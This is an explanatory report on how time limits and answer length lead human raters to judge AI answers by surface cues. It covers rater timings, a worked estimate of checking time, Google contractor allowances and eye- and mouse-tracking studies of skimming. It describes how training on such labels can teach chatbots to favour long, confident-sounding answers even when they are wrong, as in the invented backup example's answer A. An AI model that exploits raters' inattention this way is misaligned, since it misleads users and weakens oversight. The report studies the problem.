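# Time limits and surface cues when human raters compare long AI answers

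## What raters are asked to do when they compare two AI answers

Companies that build chatbots and other text-generating AI models use human judgement to train and test the models, and they collect much of it through comparisons. In a comparison, a rater sees a prompt (the user's question or request) and two answers, and says which answer is better. Raters are people whom a company or research team pays or recruits to judge AI answers. They have limited time for each comparison, but the answers can run to several pages and contain dozens of factual statements. A rater who cannot check them all may judge the answers by how long they are, how sure they sound and how thorough they look, because these are the easiest things to see.

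Comparisons became popular because they are easier than scoring each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual explanation that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate, more concise or safer. This is plausible for two short poems, but less obvious for two long answers that disagree about a fact.

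### One comparison, from prompt to label

In an invented example, an office manager asks a chatbot for a plan to copy two terabytes of files to an online backup service over a line that uploads 100 megabits per second. The plan should give the copying time, suit staff with no technical training, and end with a checklist of no more than six steps. Two models each write an answer.

Answer A is about 900 words long, with headings, bold text, a table of stages and a six-step checklist. It opens by stating flatly that the copy will take five and a half hours, so one night is enough. Answer B is about 450 words of plain paragraphs, with a five-step checklist. It estimates that the copy will take around 45 hours if the line holds its full speed, says it may well take longer, and recommends starting on a Friday evening.

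Answer B is right. File sizes are measured in bytes and line speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits. Two terabytes is therefore 16 trillion bits, which takes 160,000 seconds, or a little over 44 hours, to copy at 100 million bits a second. Answer A leaves out the factor of eight. The copying time is a checkable claim, meaning a statement that someone can find true or false by looking it up, calculating or running code. A rater can check this one with a calculator if they think to do so and know that a byte is eight bits.

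The rater sees the two answers side by side, without the models' names. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reprints fairly typical instructions, which tell raters to read both answers carefully and to judge content, not presentation. They also explain that the labels A and B switch at random between items. Each rater had 450 pairs to compare.

Raters' options vary. On Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models, a user can pick either answer, declare a tie or call both bad. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found that 17% of about 128,000 English-language votes were ties and 15% were "both bad". Other teams use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor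 one answer.

Suppose a rater reads answer A and finds it complete, skims answer B and finds it a bit thin, and clicks "A slightly better". The click is recorded as a preference label. The "slightly" may be lost, since developers commonly reduce such scales to a plain win or loss before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That leaves a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only the better of the two on the screen, so both may be wrong.

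The label doesn't show how the rater reached it. When LMArena (2025), now called Arena, released about 140,000 votes, it listed the key fields of each record: the two conversations, the outcome, counts of tokens and formatting marks, and tags for the kind of prompt. The list doesn't include the voter's reason or the time spent reading.

### What happens to the label

Developers use a large set of labels to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The finished model's scores only predict which answer raters would prefer, and do not measure truth. A wide gap between two scores predicts that nearly every rater would choose the higher-scoring answer, while equal scores predict an even split.

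Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This cycle repeats many times without anyone needing to read the answers. A modest number of human judgements can therefore shape a very large number of the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot can pick up the raters' habits.

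In the backup example, the reward model receives the pair with answer A as the winner. The data doesn't show whether A won because of the table, the confident opening or the five and a half hours. One such label does little harm, but if thousands favor long, confident answers, the reward model will fit the data by scoring those answers higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong, so preference labels are not ground truth in the way that the answers to sums are.

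### Three jobs in one label

When a rater chooses "A" or "B", that single label combines at least three judgments. The first is a matter of taste, such as whether this manager would like a full walk-through with a table or a short note. The second is whether each answer followed the instructions, such as the limit of six steps. The third is whether each answer is correct. In the backup pair, a reader might reasonably prefer A on taste, but both answers keep to the checklist limit and B is more accurate.

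Developers originally turned to preference labels for cases with no right answer. Lambert's example, in the course lecture *Lecture 8*, is a pair of poems about a goldfish. Part of the trouble is that the same kind of label now combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number.

A quick reading is more or less enough for raters to decide which answer they prefer, because preference depends a good deal on first impressions. Even then, their choices can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the task concerned personalised answers, but the result suggests that a fair share of close calls could have gone the other way.

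A rater or a program can quickly check an instruction about form, such as a request for six steps, by counting. Instructions about substance take longer to check. To decide whether a plan suits staff with no technical training, a rater has to read it as one of them would.

Correctness is different because a quick reading settles it only when the rater already knows the answer or the mistake is glaring. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, offer some evidence for the contrast. They asked raters to mark whether each of ten types of error was present, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic and stating something false. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap partly to effort, since a refusal is easy to see and a factual error takes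 work to find. Disagreement about facts is also more worrying than disagreement about a poem, because when two raters differ over whether a statement is false, one of them is wrong.

A separate group of raters gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The models date from 2023, and the raters saw two answers at a time but were not strictly comparing them. Still, a score that barely drops when an answer is false is a poor way to train a model to be accurate.

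An obvious remedy is to ask about each job separately. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, raters chose between two answers and also recorded whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. This helps, but raters' judgments on one question can still affect their judgments on another. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly called them irrelevant, but also marked them down on factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because raters placed these answers below the ones they were paired with over 97% of the time.

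A surface cue is a feature that a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, tone, formatting or the presence of citations. Surface cues can reflect real quality, since a table may help the reader and a longer answer may be more complete. In the backup pair, though, they all favour the wrong answer. To find out how often that happens, researchers compare raters' judgements with expert labels, which are judgements by people with relevant knowledge and ample time. Expert labels have limits too. Hosking and colleagues wrote their own, 300 for each error type, and conceded that the set was not strictly unbiased.

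Researchers can use expert labels to calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. If experts find errors in 100 answers and raters accept 30 of them, the rate is 30%. To measure this, researchers have to ask raters whether each answer is correct, because choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether a rater thinks either one is correct.

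### Where people still compare answers

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of feedback. Developers can do without raters when software can check an answer. In mathematics, for instance, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the pair automatically. For work that no program can verify, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names two dominant kinds of feedback, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance, with points for each.

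AI judges can do either job, and they can also be asked to mix the two, as human raters are. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) prompts its AI judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to give a single verdict of A, B or a tie. In some projects, people play only a small part. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three non-expert raters compare 150 pairs as a side check, and its training reward did not depend on them.

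Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much human labelling goes into their newest models, and Lambert says the same of the balance between human and AI labels. Lambert does report that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Companies also collect choices from their own customers when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users know their own subject better than a hired rater does, but some click more or less at random.

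Human comparisons are in high demand for testing AI models. According to Lambert, Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of launching its paid comparison service for companies. The French government also runs an arena, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyse 137,293 of its votes in *What Wins a Vote?* and note that rankings based on such votes measure what people prefer and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

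One reason to keep using human raters is that their rankings differ from those of many automatic tests. In *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings of a set of models had almost no correlation (0.10) with scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and a negative correlation (−0.30) with scores on HMMT, another competition. They correlated at 0.95 with WildBench, a test in which an AI judge rates chat answers. The correlation with WildBench could mean that AI judges have become good stand-ins for people, but it could equally mean that both respond to the same surface cues.

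The other reason is that raters sometimes notice differences in quality when comparing answers that their rubric scores miss. Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work at three levels of quality, set by the instructions given to the model. The lawyers favoured the higher-level answer in 67% of comparisons, while their rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time. The higher-level answer was also longer in over 99% of the pairs, so some of the gap between the two methods may come from a preference for length.

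### How long the answers have become

AI answers have grown much longer than many questions require. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared models' answers with reference answers of sufficient length. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family were mostly one to three times as long as the reference. Those from GPT-4, Llama 2 and several others were three to ten times as long, and those from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, both released in 2024, were often more than ten times as long. Newer models are not always wordier, however. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that call for a very short reply, and the typical excess length was about ten times greater for the wordiest model than for the tersest.

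Fradkin and colleagues provide the best data on what people see when they compare two answers. They measure length in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The average Arena answer in their data had 800 tokens, or about 600 words, and the longest tenth had more than 1,700 tokens. A rater therefore reads about 1,200 words for a typical pair, before checking anything. The votes date from 2024 and 2025, so the average excludes models released in 2026.

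Figures from companies that route requests to models are harder to use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report that average output per request on OpenRouter, one such service, rose from about 150 tokens to 400, but they attribute most of the rise to reasoning tokens, the working a model produces before its final answer.

Answers to professional tasks are longer than answers in everyday chat. In a quarter of the lawyers' comparisons, one answer was at least 962 words longer than the other, which is more than the length of the average Arena answer.

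## How much time a comparison needs and how much raters get

To compare two answers properly, a rater has to read the prompt and both answers, check their claims and then decide. The required time is how long this takes. The time allowance is how long the rater gets, whether the limit is a clock or the number of minutes the pay covers. Comparing two long answers full of facts can take well over an hour. Journalists and researchers have reported allowances from 60 seconds to about 20 minutes.

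### Estimating the required time

The estimate is a simple sum:

Required time = (words in the prompt and both answers ÷ reading speed) + (checkable claims × minutes per check) + time to decide

Reading speed is the best measured of these quantities. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The average for fiction is 260 because its words are shorter. An answer full of drug names or legal terms will therefore probably take longer to read than a typical answer with the same word count.

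Claims are harder to count, because one sentence can contain several. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts to compare long answers. Their paper, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, includes part of an AI model's answer about why people go bald on top of the head first. Roughly 50 words of that answer contain at least three checkable claims, or about one for every 17 words: hair follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to a hormone called DHT, both men and women have DHT, and the hair at the sides and back gets less sun. A stricter count would be higher, because the answer also presents two of these as causes of baldness.

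The time each check takes varies even more. A quick search will settle whether women have DHT. Whether sunlight has anything to do with baldness is a research question, and a rater could easily spend half an hour on it and still be unsure.

Suppose a rater gets a 100-word prompt and two 500-word answers, each a little shorter than the average answer on Arena. Each answer contains 20 checkable claims, one for every 25 words. Checking a claim takes two minutes on average, and the final decision takes one minute. Apart from the reading speed, these figures are round and fairly modest assumptions.

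Reading 1,100 words at 238 words a minute takes 4.6 minutes, and checking 40 claims takes 80 minutes. Adding a minute to decide brings the total to about 86 minutes, 93% of which is checking.

The total depends heavily on the two minutes allowed per check. At 30 seconds per check it would be about 26 minutes, and at five minutes it would be nearly three and a half hours. The number of claims matters almost as much. If the claims were as dense as in the baldness answer, the rater would need about two hours. If ten of the 20 claims appeared in both answers, the rater would check each shared claim only once, and the total would drop to about 66 minutes. Reading speed matters little, since reading at 175 words a minute instead of 300 adds less than three minutes.

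### What a timer leaves for checking

A rater with a timer has to do the checking in the time left after reading and deciding. Those two steps take 5.6 minutes for the pair above, so a 30-minute timer leaves about 24 minutes for checking and a 15-minute timer leaves about nine. Halving the timer cuts the checking time by about 60%, because all of the lost 15 minutes come out of checking.

Longer answers have the same effect, and they also add claims. If both answers double to 1,000 words and the timer stays at 15 minutes, reading takes almost nine minutes and leaves five for checking. The rater then has time for two or three checks instead of four or five, while the number of claims rises from 40 to 80.

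| Timer | Length of each answer | Reading | Left for checking | Claims the rater can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 words | 4.6 minutes | 24.4 minutes | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 15 minutes | 500 words | 4.6 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 4 or 5 of 40 (12%) |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 words | 8.8 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 2 or 3 of 80 (3%) |

The calculation also gives the maximum answer length for a given time limit. On the same assumptions, a rater can check everything in two answers of about 170 words each in 30 minutes. In 15 minutes, a rater can check two answers of about 80 words each, or one short paragraph per answer.

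In some ways these estimates are too low, because they assume that raters read each answer once, but people go back. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), some raters listened to recordings of the answers instead of reading them, which made it easy to see when they returned to one. In 23% of comparisons, the listener replayed the first answer after hearing the second.

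The estimates also don't account for omissions. One expert in the study by Xu and colleagues pointed out that both answers about baldness had missed a major cause, genetics. A rater could check every claim in both answers without finding that out, because noticing an omission takes knowledge of the subject or separate research.

The estimates are too high in other ways. An expert recognises many claims as true or false on sight, and plenty of claims in a long answer don't affect which answer is better. Sometimes one check is enough to decide. In the invented backup example, reading both answers (1,350 words in total) takes a little under six minutes. Checking the copying time takes perhaps another minute and settles which answer is better. The whole comparison might take eight minutes, but only if the rater picks the right claim to check. A rater who starts with the details in answer A's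 table could spend the same time and learn nothing useful.

The 86 minutes is therefore best read as the time a rater with no special knowledge would need to check everything. Few comparisons need quite that much, but when the answers are long and factual, a few minutes would be too little under any reasonable change to the assumptions.

### How long raters take

Several research teams have recorded how long comparisons take. Their tasks differ in length and difficulty, and so do their ways of keeping time.

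The quickest of the non-specialist tasks involved short answers to everyday questions. Broukhim and colleagues recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. Half read the answers and half listened to them. For each pair, the readers scored both answers with a slider, chose a winner or a tie, and could add a reason. This took them 79 seconds on average, and they rated the task's difficulty at 2.45 out of 5.

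These answers were short, judging by the listeners' times. Listeners had to play both recordings in full and averaged 136 seconds per comparison. The synthetic voice spoke at about 158 words a minute, so the two answers together can't have averaged much more than 360 words. At Brysbaert's average speed, 79 seconds is enough to read about 310 words. The readers probably had time to read most or all of each pair, but very little time to look anything up. That may not matter much for harmless everyday questions, where the label is mostly about taste.

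The readers also got faster as they went. The rate that Broukhim and colleagues report implies that the last of the 20 comparisons took about 40% less time than the first. Average scores stayed level, which the researchers take as a sign of practice rather than fading effort. That's reasonable, but average scores could stay level even if raters had stopped thinking about whether the answers were true.

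Longer answers took much more time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately challenging questions about news articles, Wikipedia pages, Yelp reviews and research papers on AI. A small AI model was given the source document and wrote two long answers to each question. Raters took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose the better answer. The researchers left out unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks, which may also have removed a few comparisons that were simply hard.

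In a fuller version of the task, raters also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra work added little time because the plain choice was already demanding, as raters had to read a difficult question and two long answers carefully. Raters highlighted about 415 words per answer. If the highlights didn't overlap, reading the two answers would have taken at least three and a half minutes, leaving about as long for the question, any look at the source document and the decision. Having the source should also make checking quicker, because the rater knows where to look.

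The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired took longer still, reporting 15 to 30 minutes per question, including the time to write a paragraph justifying each choice. They had at least a bachelor's degree in their subject, and they compared answers, some written by people and some by an AI model, to questions from Reddit. The human-written answers about history were the longest, averaging 356 words when paired with an AI answer. Checking two 350-word answers would take about an hour under the assumptions of the worked example. The experts took half that time or less, which is plausible for people who already know much of the material.

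### The lawyers who used two minutes

On this evidence, longer and harder comparisons take more time, but the legal study described earlier is an exception. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, even though the tasks included analysing court filings and drafting advice to clients.

The study's design is part of the explanation. Each lawyer who compared answers for a task saw three answers, in all three pairings. By the second pairing, the lawyer had already read one of the two answers, and by the third, both. The first comparison for each task may therefore have taken much longer than the other two, and a median would not show this.

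Even so, the lawyers can't have read everything at an ordinary pace. In about half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. Together with the typical ratios between the lengths, this suggests that the three answers for a task totalled about 4,500 words, which would take about 19 minutes to read once at 238 words a minute. Checking them against a contract or a statute would take longer. The lawyers' recorded time, including rubric scoring, averaged 4.8 minutes per judgement. Comparisons were quicker than rubric scores, so three comparisons probably took less than 15 minutes in total. The 4,500 words is a rough estimate, and lawyers may be practised at getting through long documents quickly, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest a good deal of skimming.

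Rubric scoring is more methodical than comparison, and it took longer. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one answer against its list of criteria, which included deductions for made-up material. They took less than half that time to compare two answers. Yang and colleagues present the speed of comparisons as an advantage but acknowledge that it may come partly from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

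Most of the lawyers in the study stopped long before the 20 minutes suggested by the guideline, so the guideline was not what limited them. A time allowance caps how much careful checking raters can do, but it doesn't ensure that they check carefully.

### What Google's contract raters got

Far less is known about how much time companies give raters for commercial work. The most detailed public accounts are about contract workers who rated chatbot answers for Google in 2023, when the company was preparing and improving Bard.

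Some of these raters compared answers and had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises interviews by the news site Insider. Some said they couldn't research the answers in that time, especially on technical subjects they didn't know, and ended up guessing. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

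A few months later, Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to internal documents. They did not need expertise in the subjects they rated, which included medication doses and state laws. One example in the instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

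A rater can read about 240 words in sixty seconds and about 710 in three minutes. Three minutes isn't enough to read the pair in the worked example, even without checking any claims or taking time to decide. If the answers were very short, three minutes would cover one two-minute check and a minute to decide.

Google's guidelines, however, required only light fact-checking. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but they were to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. When judging helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, raters could treat the wrong release year for the film *Moonwalker* as a minor error in an answer about Michael Jackson.

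Google also told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. Judging only which answer reads better does take less time. It doesn't require 40 fact checks, and without them the pair in the worked example takes less than six minutes. But three minutes is still too short, and a rater who has to look out for inaccurate information is judging more than style.

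Both reports rely heavily on what the workers said, and Google disputed one part of Alba's account, as described below. The figures are from 2023 and don't show what Google's raters get now, but they show that a large developer's contractors were allowed a few minutes or less on subjects where a proper check takes much longer.

The table sets these allowances beside the times that researchers recorded. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

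| Source | What raters compared or judged | Length and difficulty | Time taken | Time allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broukhim and colleagues | Everyday chatbot answers | At most about 360 words per pair; difficulty 2.45 out of 5 | 79 seconds (mean) | – |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Answers based on a source document | Probably 800 words or more per pair; deliberately challenging questions | 419 seconds (mean, outliers removed) | – |
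| Xu and colleagues | Answers in the expert's own subject | Human-written history answers averaged 356 words; experts also wrote a justification | 15 to 30 minutes (the experts' own estimate) | Flat pay of $3.25 per item |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal work, judged by lawyers | Gap of 595 words or more in about half of the pairs; professional tasks | 1.92 minutes (median) | 20 minutes suggested |
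| Search Engine Land | Two chatbot answers, for Google | Some technical or complex subjects | – | 60 seconds to several minutes |
| Alba | Chatbot answers, for Google | Subjects included drug doses and state laws | – | As little as 3 minutes |

### Timers, targets and flat pay

A hard timer, an average-time target and flat pay per item all limit the time a rater can spend, but in different ways, and the differences matter most for long answers.

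A hard timer ends the item when the time runs out. Every item of a given type gets the same maximum, and a rater who finishes an easy one early can't save the spare minutes for a hard one. The timer also discourages long checks. A rater with four minutes left has little reason to start a check that might take five, so raters will tend to check claims that can be verified quickly.

An average-time target is looser, because it applies across many comparisons. Suppose the target is five minutes and a rater has ten comparisons to do. If one of them takes 23 minutes, the rater can still meet the target by finishing the other nine in three minutes each. The rater can therefore spend more time on hard comparisons, provided there are enough easy ones to make up for them. If all ten pairs are long, the rater has to miss the target or hurry.

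Targets of this kind are common in data work, where they are called AETs, for average estimated time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, found that more than half of those with an AET thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey was small, was run by a trade union and a campaign group, and covered other kinds of data work as well as comparisons. It reports the workers' opinions, but they are well placed to know when they run out of time.

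If a company estimates how long a comparison takes from the times of earlier raters, the estimate will include the effect of any shortcuts those raters took. Broukhim and colleagues also observed that raters sped up with practice, which suggests that a target based on practised raters will be too tight for someone who has just started.

Outsiders can't always tell whether raters have a strict time limit or only a target. One of Google's contract raters told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged people who took too long, which would make even a loose target feel like a strict limit. Google disputed this and said the contractor was responsible for reviewing its workers' performance.

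Flat pay per item sets no time limit, but each extra minute lowers the rater's hourly earnings. Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question, so an expert who took 15 minutes earned $13 an hour, and one who took 30 minutes earned $6.50. The time allowance that a flat rate implies is the pay per item divided by the hourly rate that the rater expects. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey by the Communications Workers of America, $3.25 pays for 13 minutes.

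A conscientious rater can go beyond that, and these experts evidently did. Unlike a timer, flat pay lets raters decide how long to spend. But every additional check takes unpaid time, and the longest and hardest items take the most.

### Whether allowances keep up with longer answers

An allowance would have to grow quickly with answer length to keep pace with the required time. Under the worked example's assumptions, every 100 words added to either answer adds four claims and about 8.4 minutes of required time. Doubling both answers from 500 to 1,000 words raises the required time from 86 minutes to about 170.

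No published figures show how one company's time limits for raters changed as its chatbot's answers got longer, so the evidence is indirect. Google's raters had different limits for different tasks, which suggests some adjustment. But the complaints about guessing were especially common on technical and complex subjects, so the adjustment was probably too small for the subjects that most needed it.

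The research projects mostly allowed the same pay or time for every comparison. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 in all seven subjects, although the history questions were the most complex and had the longest answers. Yang and colleagues suggested 20 minutes for every legal judgement. Two legal answers of 1,500 words each would take more than 12 minutes to read. If a lawyer used the full 20 minutes and took one of them to decide, about six would be left for checking, enough for three claims out of 120. Lawyers can judge many legal claims without looking them up, so they'd get through more than three, but the guideline suggests the same 20 minutes for a pair a quarter as long.

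The time raters take is only weak evidence of how much they need. Raters took 79 seconds on short everyday answers, seven minutes on long ones, and 15 minutes or more when they were experts, but lawyers took only two minutes on some of the longest answers. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the effect of length from that of pay, instructions or the kind of rater. But they do show that we can't simply assume people will slow down when there is more to read.

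Cost is an obvious reason for short time limits. Alba reports that some of the Google contractors earned as little as $14 an hour. At that rate, a three-minute comparison costs 70 cents in wages, and the 86-minute comparison in the worked example costs about $20. For 100,000 comparisons, the totals are $70,000 and about $2 million. If the chatbot's answers doubled in length, checking every claim would cost about $4 million, while the three-minute comparisons would still cost $70,000.

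## What raters do when they cannot check everything

A rater who runs out of time still has to give a verdict. In the invented backup example, the rater reads the opening of answer A closely and the rest faster, and by the end of the table the plan looks competent. The rater then skims answer B and counts the steps in both checklists, because counting is easy, and finds both within the limit. The rater still hasn't checked the copying time, but assumes that five and a half hours is right because answer A has looked good so far.

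A rater who cannot check everything may skim the answers, form an early impression, check what is easy and rely on that impression for the rest. Even a careful, honest rater can do this. The evidence for each step comes from different studies, most of which used texts much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

### Reading time and the length of the text

Researchers who build search engines have studied hurried reading for decades, because they pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query. Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-Based Calibration of Effectiveness Measures*, proposed a formula for how long a document takes to process. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) gives the values that they estimated from a user study:

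Time in seconds = 7.8 + (0.018 × words in the document)

A 100-word document therefore takes about 10 seconds and a 1,000-word document about 26. Each extra word adds 0.018 seconds, or more than 3,300 words a minute, which is 14 times the average reading speed that Brysbaert found. Nobody reads that fast, so people must have skipped most of the extra text.

Two other studies, both from the 1990s and cited in *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), found no clear link between reading time and message length. They looked at people reading messages on Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups, and the time these readers spent depended on their interest. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (Oard and Kim) reports that the first study followed eight users for six weeks and found that they spent longer on the messages they rated highly. These users were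 reading for themselves and could stop reading a dull message at once.

Interest seems to affect reading time less when the task is someone else's and there is a deadline. Kelly and Belkin (2001), in *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction*, analysed the reading times of six people who had a fixed period to find documents on topics they hadn't chosen. The participants spent an average of 28 seconds on documents they saved as relevant and 26 on the others, and the most common time for both was about 10 seconds. Kelly and Belkin suspect that the participants felt they had to hurry. Six people is a very small sample, but their situation is closer to a paid rater's than that of someone reading Usenet for pleasure.

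In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, 49 people judged whether passages of 12 to 151 words were relevant to a question. Some read the passages and others listened to them. The readers took 14 seconds on the shortest group of passages, which averaged 25 words, and 22 seconds on the longest, which averaged 140. That difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, it means they got through the extra 115 words at nearly 900 words a minute.

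The listeners couldn't skim or speed up the recording, and their times rose from 17 seconds to 45. But even they answered about two-thirds of the way through the longest passages, on average. The experiment let them answer once half of a recording had played.

None of this did much harm, since accuracy didn't differ significantly between short and long passages. But raters can often judge relevance without reading everything. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020) found that the relevant parts of a web document tend to come early, so a reader who stops after the opening has usually seen them. False statements can appear anywhere. Answer A's mistake is in its first line, but it could as easily have been in the fourth row of the table.

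There is less evidence about length and time when people compare AI answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses MultiPref, a set of about 10,500 comparisons that includes the time each person spent. Two experts and two crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) judged each comparison. The paper groups comparisons by rater and by length to allow for differences in reading time, so that quick choices can serve as a sign of strong preferences.

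Even with this adjustment, the times did little to help predict preferences. A reward model trained with them predicted the raters' majority choice 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for one trained with random values instead. So a fast choice in this data wasn't reliably an easy one. But the recorded times include answering extra questions and writing reasons, so they are an imprecise measure of reading time.

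People can slow down when a task demands it, as did the raters who spent seven minutes on two long answers. CH-Wang and colleagues wonder whether having to compare two answers forced the raters to read carefully.

### Watching raters read

Total time doesn't show which parts of an answer a rater read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what raters read. The researchers tracked the mouse because eye trackers, the usual tool for studying reading, are hard to use outside a laboratory. They blurred all the text on the screen, and raters had to move the cursor over the words to reveal them.

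The raters were 300 native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each judged ten of the 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and three people judged each pair. The instructions told them to read both answers carefully and choose the more helpful one. There is no mention of a timer, but raters received only $3 for a tutorial and all ten comparisons. Each had roughly 3,000 to 3,500 words to read, which takes 13 to 15 minutes at Brysbaert's average reading speed. At $15 an hour, $3 pays for 12 minutes.

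The raters uncovered 55% of the words in the answers for long enough to count as reading. They didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since people pass over words such as "a" and "the" in ordinary reading. They rarely skipped words near the start of an answer, but skipped more as it went on. They also skipped about 39% more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often made up their minds partway through the text.

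In 54% of comparisons, raters went back to something they had already read. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of comparisons and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of those who went back, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues read this as a final check before submitting. If so, the check is one-sided, because a rater who looks again only at the favourite won't find out whether the other answer was better than it first seemed.

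Raters who notice something odd in an answer may still choose it. In one example, a user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise was its use as a weapon. The rater lingered on that phrase and then chose that answer.

De Langis and colleagues also compared raters who agreed about a pair with raters who disagreed. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Those who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. Pairs of similar quality probably cause both the slower reading and the disagreement, so this difference doesn't show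 that reading slowly makes raters disagree.

Raters uncovered almost the same share of words when they agreed (58%) as when they disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. They may be right, but agreement is a poor test of label quality, because three raters who all stop reading before a false claim near the end can all give the same wrong label.

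*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, used real eye tracking on 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they rated pairs of answers and chose between them. The answers averaged only 58 words, yet the participants' eyes skipped about half of the words. Participants spent slightly longer per word on answers that the original dataset had marked as worse, possibly just because worse answers are harder to read. They could decline up to a third of the prompts if they felt they didn't know enough about the subject.

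Both studies used answers much shorter than the 600-word average on Arena. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items, and their answers averaged 130 to 142 words. People probably skip more when answers are longer, but these experiments can't confirm it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It tracks gaze and mouse movements on answers long enough to need scrolling, and randomly requests bullet points to test whether layout changes where people look. But its participants ask non-factual questions, so it isn't designed to show how people check facts.

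### What experts and crowdworkers mention

Cursor and eye movements show only where raters look. The reasons raters write down give some evidence of what they are looking for. Xu and colleagues compared 50 justifications from their experts with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering. They noted which of nine qualities each justification mentioned and which had decided the choice.

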